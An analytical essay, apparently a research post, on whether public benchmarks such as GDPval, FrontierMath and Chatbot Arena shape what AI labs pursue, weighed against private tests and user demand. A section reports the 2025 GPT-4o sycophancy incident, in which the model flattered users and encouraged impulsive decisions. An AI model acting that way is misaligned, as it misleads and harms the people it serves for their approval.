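At the usual prices, 480 tasks would cost a lab between $96,000 and $960,000. The lab would also pay for computing, which the startup Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task. Getting a task free therefore saves between 8% and 45% of the total cost of training on it. A lab that spent $30 million on tasks at $2,000 each would have 15,000, about thirty times as many as *APEX-Agents* contains. For a frontier lab, a release of this size is a modest addition, unless the tasks are unusually good or cover work for which nobody sells tasks.

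### GDPval before and after publication

OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of professional work, in September 2025. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose up to five occupations in each, favouring those whose workers earn the most in total and do mostly digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Each task went through about five human reviews.

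The full set has 1,320 tasks, and a typical one takes a professional about seven hours. At median wages, all the work is worth about $517,000, excluding the cost of the reviews. OpenAI could clearly afford to make such a test for its own use.

Grading is slow because an expert in the same occupation has to compare the model's work with a human's, without being told which is which, and each comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which adds up to about as many hours as a person works in a year. OpenAI therefore trained an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

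The experts' comments showed that GPT-5 lost to the humans mainly through formatting errors. Over half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares, for example. The researchers wrote a prompt that told the model to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The share of agents that inspected their own work rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The experts' preference for the model's work rose by 5 percentage points. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) adds that the company tested whether it could raise the GDPval score further by training an experimental version of GPT-5, and found that it could.

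OpenAI had done all this before it released any tasks, so the information effect on OpenAI did not depend on publication. The company said it wanted to communicate progress transparently and help other researchers, and it invited professionals and customers to contribute to later versions. It released the prompts and files for the 220 tasks and let outsiders use the automatic grader. Publication also brought independent scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs the 220 tasks with its own software and has a panel of judges compare the results in pairs, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. By February 2026 it was calling its version of GDPval its main measure of general performance as an agent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI can now see how an outside tester ranks its models and everyone else's on tasks that OpenAI chose.

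OpenAI's models have not always ranked first. In OpenAI's own first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came top, with 47.6% of its products at least as good as the human's. An Anthropic model also led Artificial Analysis's ranking in February 2026.

OpenAI's GDPval gave competitors a sixth of its tasks, a grader, a list of 44 occupations and the prompt that had improved GPT-5. It also reported that Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost to human experts because they had not followed instructions, and that Gemini and Grok frequently left out files they had said they would provide. A frontier lab could have commissioned all of this for itself, though it might have taken some months.

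Anthropic's results are good evidence that a frontier lab could become strong at office work without GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models before OpenAI had released any of the benchmark's tasks, so Anthropic had developed the ability some other way. OpenAI tested the model through Claude's ordinary interface to include a new feature for creating files, which suggests that Anthropic was already working on documents and spreadsheets. This evidence does not show whether private tests were the reason, and Anthropic could also draw on the other public benchmarks that existed by then.

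Later scores are harder to interpret. On Artificial Analysis's ranking in late 2026, models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google held places 11 to 15, separated by only 16 points, less than the margin of error for any one of them. Developers could have produced models with such close scores by pursuing the same public target, or by serving customers who all wanted the same office work done.

### Who owned FrontierMath

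OpenAI developed GDPval itself. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because its staff wanted a better way to measure what AI could do. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch approached several possible funders for the rest of the work and reached an agreement with OpenAI.

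According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had the problems and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming the company, and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The model solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and Epoch has accepted that it should have told them.

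In the LessWrong discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath material, and he pointed to the holdout set as a safeguard. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter bruce noted that this set did not exist yet, and Epoch's own statement says it was still finalising the set's 50 problems. So nobody could have used the set to check o3's score when OpenAI announced the model.

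Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems is a rough check. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both the holdout problems and the other 250, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two scores. A smaller gap would therefore be weak evidence that a developer had trained on the problems it could see.

OpenAI has said that FrontierMath data did not guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This is plausible for o3, because Epoch had begun collecting the problems only a few months earlier. The agreement gives less assurance about later models. As Besiroglu described it, OpenAI promised not to use the problems in training. A lab can keep that promise and still hill-climb on the benchmark by running the problems on every saved copy of a model, keeping the copy that scores best, and studying the failures.

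OpenAI could have had this target even if nobody had published the benchmark. It paid for the problems, owned them and later commissioned harder ones, so it evidently wanted a test of this kind and could have kept one to itself. It could also have hired mathematicians through a data vendor. But Epoch had the idea and recruited the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to write problems for a company's private use. Without Epoch, OpenAI would probably have got a similar test later, or a worse one. That dependence was on Epoch's work rather than on publication, because once Epoch had delivered the problems, OpenAI could measure its models on them whether or not anyone else knew they existed.

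Other labs have less access to FrontierMath than OpenAI does. According to Epoch AI's current description, the benchmark has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset. Competitors can see their scores and the 12 public problems. They learn that professional-level mathematics is worth pursuing, and they can pay mathematicians to write more problems, but they cannot practise on the benchmark as OpenAI can. Any strong effect of the benchmark on these labs would have to come through publicity or imitation.

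A lab's internal tests can contain errors too. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in a benchmark it had announced more than a year and a half earlier. A lab that relied on an uncorrected copy during that time may have rejected better models because of wrong answers in the key.

### Choosing what to measure

Office work and advanced mathematics were obvious things to test, but other useful abilities may be harder to identify. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*: "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." He adds that raising a score costs a great deal, but that developers understand how to do it much better than they understand how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

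If Lambert is right, the most valuable part of a benchmark may be the decision about what to test. Once somebody has published a design that shows which tasks are worth having, a lab can buy hundreds of them. Labs cannot simply leave the design to their models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful.

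Still, a frontier lab is better placed to choose targets than most people who publish benchmarks. It can see what its own staff struggle to delegate, and a company with a popular product can turn its users' requests into tasks. Barber and Denain report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this. OpenAI found GDPval's 44 occupations in government statistics. Labs can also get ideas for new tests from earlier ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing details. The researchers now plan to test how models handle vague requests. Outsiders who publish benchmarks face Lambert's problem too, with less information, and most of them will pick targets the labs have already thought of. His objection therefore applies mainly to the unusual benchmark that identifies something important the labs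 had overlooked.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment without losing old skills, might be such a gap. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) observes that progress in AI often owes less to theory than to large-scale experiments and benchmark performance. He also lists among the field's regularities that models tend to forget what they knew when developers retrain them on new data, a well-known weakness. If benchmarks drive progress, this weakness may have lasted partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for overcoming it.

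One objection to this suggestion is that continual learning may simply be hard. Labs can already measure forgetting with regression tests, but it is much harder to measure whether a model gets better at a job over several months, as a new employee does, because each result takes months. That delay would slow both a public benchmark and the training itself, so it could explain both the lack of good benchmarks and the lack of progress. If somebody published a fast and convincing test of continual learning and several labs then improved quickly at it, that would suggest the lack of a benchmark had been holding them back.

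Another objection is that private tests draw heavily on public ones. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described coding environments that began as tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified and only later came to resemble a programmer's working day. Prime Intellect, which pays people to build environments, has offered bounties for versions of prominent benchmarks. OpenAI presents GDPval as the latest in a series that began with academic tests such as MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in dozens of subjects. It also calls earlier academic tests and coding competitions essential to advancing models' reasoning.

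This is a serious problem for the claim that public benchmarks as a whole have made no difference. It is less of a problem for the claim that one more benchmark would make no difference, because a lab that has learned to write coding tasks can keep writing them without a new public test. A benchmark in a new form is the exception. Its errors are independent of those in the public tests a lab has copied, so it is especially informative to that lab.

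### Research ability, where private tests are weakest

The premise is most secure for abilities that a grader can check quickly and cheaply, such as fixing a bug or filling in a spreadsheet. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. To keep up, METR has had to add tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended. Reinforcement learning has worked well in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. It is harder to apply to decisions like choosing a research direction, which may take a long time to prove right or wrong.

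The available evidence from inside AI companies fits this. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) found that when progress was easy to verify, AI agents there completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. The agents did significantly worse at work that required strategic judgment.

Unlike outsiders, a lab can test models against a record of its own research. It could show a model what a team knew in March, ask which experiment to run next, and compare the answer with what the team had found out by June. Outsiders can only guess whether any lab does this systematically. The record would be biased, because the lab knows the results of only the experiments it chose to run.

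Internal data can be hard to interpret, even for the company that has it. METR had access to internal metrics at Anthropic and could interview staff, yet it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. The study asked how much AI was speeding up the whole company, which is a broader question than how good one model is at research. But if Anthropic could measure its models' research ability precisely, the broader question would presumably have been easier to answer.

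So the first premise is doubtful for research ability. A public benchmark would not necessarily do better, since its makers would face the same slow and ambiguous results without the lab's records. Most public benchmarks for research will probably measure the parts that are easy to check, which labs already test. The worrying case is a public benchmark whose makers find a way to grade research judgment reliably with little time or money. Labs could use the grader for training as well as testing, and nothing in their present suites could substitute for it.

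## Whether user demand and revenue lead to the same abilities

A lab may be able to test an ability in private and still have no reason to improve it. The argument's second premise is that users, revenue or the lab's own work already provide a reason. Demand can replace a public benchmark as a target only if it reaches the people who train the model in a form they can act on.

### How demand reaches training

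Usage logs give the broadest view. A developer can use a language model to sort requests into categories, so its staff can see what people use the product for without reading their conversations. Anthropic (2026) samples Claude's traffic often enough to see hourly patterns. In its June usage report, recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and tax questions were eight times as common just before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. A developer that notices such a pattern can write training tasks that resemble those requests.

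User ratings can enter training directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during reinforcement learning, the company scores the model's responses with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version of a model to a small group of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people who have the old version. If 10,000 users each choose between two answers and 51% prefer the new model's, the result is two standard errors from an even split, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI can detect much smaller differences. It uses these tests mainly to decide whether to release a version, but a lab that builds each new version from the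 ones users preferred is also optimizing its models for users' preferences.

Business customers can tell a developer what they need. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 Anthropic customers each spend more than $100,000. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) describes the volatility of the company's large customers as a risk to its stability. Anthropic therefore has good reason to pay attention when a large customer sends it a task that Claude failed.

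Sales figures are more useful for setting budgets than for planning a training run, because a developer can't work out from revenue alone which skill to train. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% over the third quarter of 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this disappointing for the company. He thinks its models had fallen behind in practical quality, but also mentions problems with data retention and claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

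Employees who use a model in their own work can report a failure the same day, along with the files and every step the model took. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens (units of text) that OpenAI's staff got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. OpenAI does not limit how much its staff use these tools, so they are likely to run into agents' weaknesses sooner than most customers do.

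Labs publish little about how quickly or how well these signals work, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Signal | Speed | Noise | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Hours | Low for common tasks | Identifies the task, but not whether the answer was good |
| Ratings | Hours to collect, longer to train on | High for any one rating, with a bias towards pleasing answers | A thumbs-down comes without a reason |
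| A/B tests | Days or weeks | Low with many users, but with the same bias | Compares whole versions of a model |
| Customer requests | Weeks or months | High, because a few customers may have unusual needs | Can include the exact task that failed |
| Sales by product | Months | High, because prices and rivals also matter | Identifies a market, but rarely a skill |
| Staff use | Same day | Moderate, because staff are not typical users | Includes the full record of a failure |

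### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update trained partly on user feedback made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

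A small change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse which answer the training favours. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer is 0.2 ahead on the main signal and 0.4 behind on ratings. If the total reward is a weighted sum, the flattering answer gets the higher reward once ratings have more than half as much weight as the main signal.

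OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI put the users' response ahead of the testers' concerns. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its community forum (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

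This case supports part of the premise, because ordinary users' ratings changed the model without any public benchmark. But a high rating differs from demand for an ability, because people rate an answer when they see it and may not find out until much later that its advice was bad. The A/B test could not catch the mistake because its users probably preferred agreeable answers, as did the people whose ratings were used in training. A larger test would have had the same bias.

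OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It didn't need a public benchmark to do this, though a well-known one might have led it to act sooner.

### Requests and revenue

A developer that ranked abilities by the number of consumer requests would not put coding near the top. In October 2026 OpenAI released data on a million ChatGPT requests a month from adult consumers. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, gives these shares:

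| Requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related requests of any kind | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The data leave out business accounts and Codex, so the fall in programming is probably partly due to programmers moving to agents. The mix of users has changed too. In its March report on Claude, Anthropic (2026) describes a common pattern in which early adopters favour valuable uses such as coding, and later ones bring a much wider range of tasks.

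Claude's users do more coding. Coding was still the most common use of Claude's chat product in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder. In Anthropic's June report, code and other technical work made up about a sixth of the outputs from chat and Cowork, an agent for general work. Because the first figure measures the tasks people brought and the second measures what Claude produced, they do not establish a decline.

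Coding matters more to revenue. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement in February that Claude Code, its coding agent, had run-rate revenue of over $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Run-rate revenue is typically the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. A later post by Willison (2026) puts the figure for the whole company at $14 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Claude Code therefore rose from less than about 14% of the total to about 18% in six weeks, and accounted for at least a quarter of the company's growth. These figures exclude anything other companies paid to use Claude in their own coding tools. Users of Claude's enterprise product who do not code average under $75 a month.

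Counting users can also hide the people who use a model most. Among individuals who used ChatGPT or Codex in a four-week period, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it generated 16.5% of the group's tokens. Anthropic found that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. A lab that charges by the token would earn more from the better-paid work.

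A lab that chooses which abilities to develop from its usage logs may choose different ones from a lab that goes by revenue. ChatGPT's consumer requests would lead a lab to work on practical advice and pictures, while Anthropic's sales would lead it to work on programming.

### Coding has customers

Competition for paying programmers has already affected at least one lab's priorities. Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI, in Duel With Anthropic, Doubles Down on AI That Writes Software* that OpenAI was putting more effort into its coding tools because of competition from Anthropic. They also credited programmers with much of ChatGPT's growth into a multibillion-dollar business. Because code is easy to check, a lab can also turn demand for it into training tasks more easily than demand for, say, career advice.

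Revenue explains why labs work on coding now better than it explains why they started. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, so labs had a public benchmark for coding agents before those agents earned much revenue. But programmers were already paying for ChatGPT by then, and the labs' own engineers had an obvious use for an AI that could program, so it is unclear how much the early benchmarks contributed. That uncertainty matters less for a coding benchmark published today, because labs now have ample reason to improve at programming without it. A new benchmark could still increase their effort somewhat, since strong demand does not cancel a benchmark's effect in the model by Haupt and colleagues.

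### AI research is something labs want for themselves

Charlie Steiner asked on LessWrong about benchmarks for programming and AI research. In AI research, the labs are customers for their own models. Tom's Hardware reports that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before early 2025. By October, Claude was writing 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT.

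Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible later stage, called closing the loop, in which agents could build and train models. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share-listing documents to mean that this is the core of its business plan, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has also written that it sees early signs in its current models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. These labs have a motive to automate AI research even without a leaderboard.

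Staff who work with agents every day also get a more exact idea of what the agents lack. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now spend time building tools to monitor agents, and hiring managers put more emphasis on judgment. Anthropic's staff can tell from their own work, without an outside test, that they would benefit from an agent whose work needed less checking.

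Anthropic has its own test for one part of AI research. According to *The Research Loop*, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Software can grade this task, but it can't grade the choice of a research question.

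Strong demand could increase the effect of a public benchmark of research judgment. A lab that badly wants an ability but cannot measure it has researchers and computing power ready to use once someone publishes a good test. This supports Steiner's worry about a benchmark that grades research judgment well, but gives much less reason to worry about another test of making code run faster.

### Mathematics without many customers

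Demand is a poorer explanation for research mathematics. In the ChatGPT data, mathematics, programming and data analysis form one category with a 4.6% share. Anthropic's June report found that calculations are among the outputs that leave Claude the least discretion, and that mathematical queries are characteristic of coursework, which does not involve proving open conjectures.

The prize money is small too. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. Labs invested in mathematics anyway, and in 2026 their models solved famous open problems.

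Labs may pursue research mathematics because they hope that mathematical skills will improve their models' general reasoning, including in the coding and scientific work that customers pay for. Research mathematics would then be a by-product of ordinary demand. This explains why labs train on a lot of mathematics, but a lab that only wanted better general reasoning did not need to attempt problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. It might still do so once ordinary exercises became too easy for its models.

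Prestige gives labs another reason, since a proof of a famous conjecture gets more news coverage than a homework score. But this only works if other people already know and care about the problem.

Mathematicians posed such problems long before language models existed. David Hilbert presented a list of 23 in 1900, and Paul Erdős posed hundreds more during the twentieth century. Lists like these are close to public benchmarks, because anyone can read the problems and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a solution. The lists don't provide a score, but a model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem nobody has solved.

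These explanations are compatible. A lab that has trained a model to reason can try it on a list of open problems at modest extra cost, and gains prestige if it solves one. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which suggests that it also wanted a graded measure of research-level skill. The reasons would be easier to separate if labs put the same effort into a field with checkable answers, few customers and no famous problems. Success there would favour the general-reasoning explanation.

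One more mathematics benchmark probably changes little, because labs already have more unsolved problems than they can use. But because mathematics had plenty of public targets, the mathematical achievements of 2026 do not show that labs would pursue an unprofitable ability without such targets.

### Abilities that nobody can buy yet

In forum debates about benchmarks, some people argue that a new benchmark changes little because labs are companies and mostly pursue what is economically valuable. They say labs are already trying to improve valuable abilities and have no commercial reason to want dangerous ones that earn nothing, such as help with biological weapons. The argument applies to mathematics only if general reasoning counts as the valuable product. It also assumes that labs can already recognise which abilities will be valuable.

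Usage data are limited evidence of which new abilities users want, because people mostly ask models to do things they can already do. The share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Many of those users presumably had tasks that long before, but had no reason to give them to an agent that would fail.

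Scientists' use of Claude has a similar bias. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, though Anthropic estimated that it took only 27.6% of their working time. In a survey, scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to research results than data analysis. A lab that trained only on its usage logs would put more effort into data analysis and might neglect the work scientists consider more important.

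But Anthropic found this out by asking scientists, without needing a benchmark. Labs can also look at wages. Employers pay people for much work that no model can yet do, and OpenAI used wage data in this way when it chose the occupations for GDPval. Labs can therefore use demand to identify an ability before any model has it, as long as people are already paid to do the work.

Revenue is a much less useful guide when an ability is valuable but nobody buys it separately. For example, employers want staff who learn on the job, but the salaries they pay don't show what a model should remember after six months or how to grade it. Anyone designing a benchmark for continual learning would have to decide both, and labs could then start work on a definite problem. METR's time horizon may have done something like this for long tasks. Employers had always wanted to delegate more work at once, and METR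 turned that wish into a number that researchers could compare between models. Some participants in the forum debates believe labs already optimise for METR's measure, though labs would have had commercial reasons to work on long tasks without it.

The premise therefore holds for coding, for most paid office work and, because of the labs' own needs, for AI research. It holds for mathematics as a way to train general reasoning, but it does not explain why labs went after famous open problems. It is weakest for abilities that people only vaguely want, or that neither customers nor labs have thought to ask for. A benchmark maker worried about acceleration can start by checking whether anyone already pays people to do what the test measures.

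## What a public score rewards that a private one does not

A lab with good private tests and plenty of paying customers can still want to do well on a public benchmark, because other people will see the result. The argument's third premise is that this visibility adds no strong further motive. Announcing an internal score is a poor substitute for a public one, because outsiders cannot check it or compare it with a rival's. Anthropic can report how much faster Claude Mythos Preview made its training code, but a customer cannot find out how Google's model would have done on the same code.

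### Who acts on a public score

A company buying access to a model may start with the ones at the top of a leaderboard. If a lab loses sales that way, its sales staff will ask for a better score, and managers may move researchers to the ability the leaderboard tests. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) says that companies look for benchmarks to choose among competing models, but gives no examples.

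Spending on evaluation is firmer evidence, though it is hard to interpret. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Arena earns this by selling detailed analyses of models' performance to labs and businesses, but the total does not show how much each group pays. The ranking is free to view, so these customers are paying for something it does not give them. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, businesses are no longer satisfied with standardised test scores and want to know which model suits their own needs. A buyer that tests models on its own documents has less reason to care about their public rank, which supports the premise.

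Investors could respond to a rising score by giving a lab more money for chips and staff, as Cotra and Dickens worried. The evidence for this is thin. AI Directory cites TechCrunch reporting that Arena's rankings can influence funding, launch dates and marketing, but does not name a deal that depended on one. There seems to be no public evidence that scores attract recruits. A talented researcher may well prefer to join a lab that is winning, but pay, colleagues and access to chips are also reasons to choose a leading lab.

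Journalists matter mainly because they pass scores on to everyone else. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of a Forbes article about GPT-4 beating 90% of people who take the bar exam. They argue that developers who top benchmarks win downloads, citations and trust, and that these rewards shape what the field builds. This is plausible, but they do not link any of these rewards to a decision inside a lab.

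The most direct evidence about rival teams comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which describes a week in November 2024 when the top place on Chatbot Arena changed hands three times. An experimental Gemini model from Google took it on the 14th, OpenAI's new version of GPT-4o took it on the 20th, and another Gemini model won it back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think this would have been unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once. A lab can pick a different version or bring forward a release within a week, but it cannot develop a new ability that quickly. The episode therefore suggests that labs respond to each other's scores when they decide what to release, but it is weak evidence about what they decide to research. Leaderboards also do not show whether a lab moves researchers to another project after seeing a rival's score.

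### The scores that companies choose to show

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied which results companies present to the public. They chose 11 prominent developers, seven Western and four Chinese, and recorded by hand every benchmark in the main announcement of each of the 139 models these developers released in 2025. They left out model cards and research papers because they wanted to know how companies advertise their models to a general audience. Of the 139 announcements, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark.

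| What Baack and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Different benchmarks highlighted | 231 |
| Highlighted by only one developer | 146 (63.2%) |
| Highlighted in only one release | 89 (38.5%) |
| Published in 2024 or 2025 | 59.7% |
| Created at least partly by a developer that used it on its own model | 36 |
| Share of releases with the most popular benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025 | 46.8% |
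| Share of releases with the tenth most highlighted, a multilingual version of MMLU | 24.5% |

They did not measure how many benchmarks a developer keeps from one release to the next. The closest figure is the 38.5% of benchmarks that appeared only once, which overstates the turnover because a benchmark that came out in November had few chances to appear again. But during the year, announcements gave less space to mathematics, coding and general reasoning and more to work by agents, and all 12 benchmarks for strategic planning were new in 2025. A developer that works hard on a benchmark may therefore find that nobody is interested in the score by the time its next model is ready, unless the benchmark catches on.

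A company can run many tests, look at the results and then announce only what Baack and colleagues call a "curated subset". If two equally good models each have an even chance of winning on each of 20 benchmarks, each company will have about ten wins to announce, and the benchmarks will have changed the announcements but not the models. A lab that can leave out a bad result has little reason to spend months improving it. This limits how much a public score on a typical new benchmark influences what labs work on, but not for the few benchmarks that readers expect to see, because leaving out one of those would look suspicious.

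Humanity's Last Exam belongs to that small group. It was the ninth most popular benchmark in the sample and the sixth among models whose weights are not public. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after July 2025, when FutureHouse published its report on the faulty answers. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found it still in the tables for two big launches in September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

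A lab that only wanted to learn about its model would have little use for questions with doubtful answers. Labs more likely keep quoting the exam because readers know its name and rivals quote it too, advantages that no private test has. But a lab that has already run the test can quote the score with little extra effort, so these launch tables do not prove that anyone worked to raise the score.

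### What labs have paid for a score

The money a lab spends to score well on a benchmark is better evidence of its motives than a score listed in a table. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids being transformed, then applies it to a new grid. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says that companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on it. The paper gives the figure second-hand and does not name the companies.

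If the figure is right, a lab has paid about as much for one public result as it would for a private suite of 500 tasks, so it must have expected the result to be worth at least that much. Part of the value may have been information, since an expensive run shows how much a model gains from extra computing. But most of it was more likely publicity, because the lab could have learned the same thing from its own puzzles, without following anyone else's rules or deadlines.

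The sum is still tiny next to a frontier lab's computing budget, and a lab might pay that much for a good headline without changing its research plans. Computing bought for the test lets the model think for longer or make more attempts, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model is no better afterwards. Investors and competitors may still learn from the result what more computing can achieve.

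Staff time would be a more telling measure, but labs do not publish those figures. If a lab assigned 20 researchers to ARC-AGI for six months, the benchmark would be influencing its research on a scale that might matter.

### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they found the model worse than some ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", slightly different from the one it had released. The leaderboard's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge for themselves, added the released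 version to the leaderboard and changed their rules.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft). Meta evidently cared enough about its public scores to prepare a special model for one leaderboard. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model, so they did not benefit from that preparation.

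The month after Maverick's rise began, Arena's operators also answered a broader complaint. Singh and colleagues had gathered records of two million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and competes with the companies they criticise. They found that developers could test many unreleased versions of a model under false names, see all the scores and then release the version that did best. Between January and March 2025, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

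Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is probably a lucky one. Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models scored in between. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. They used a simulation to estimate how much a developer gains from testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

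Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It added that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, and that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had room for. Arena calculated that a developer that tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

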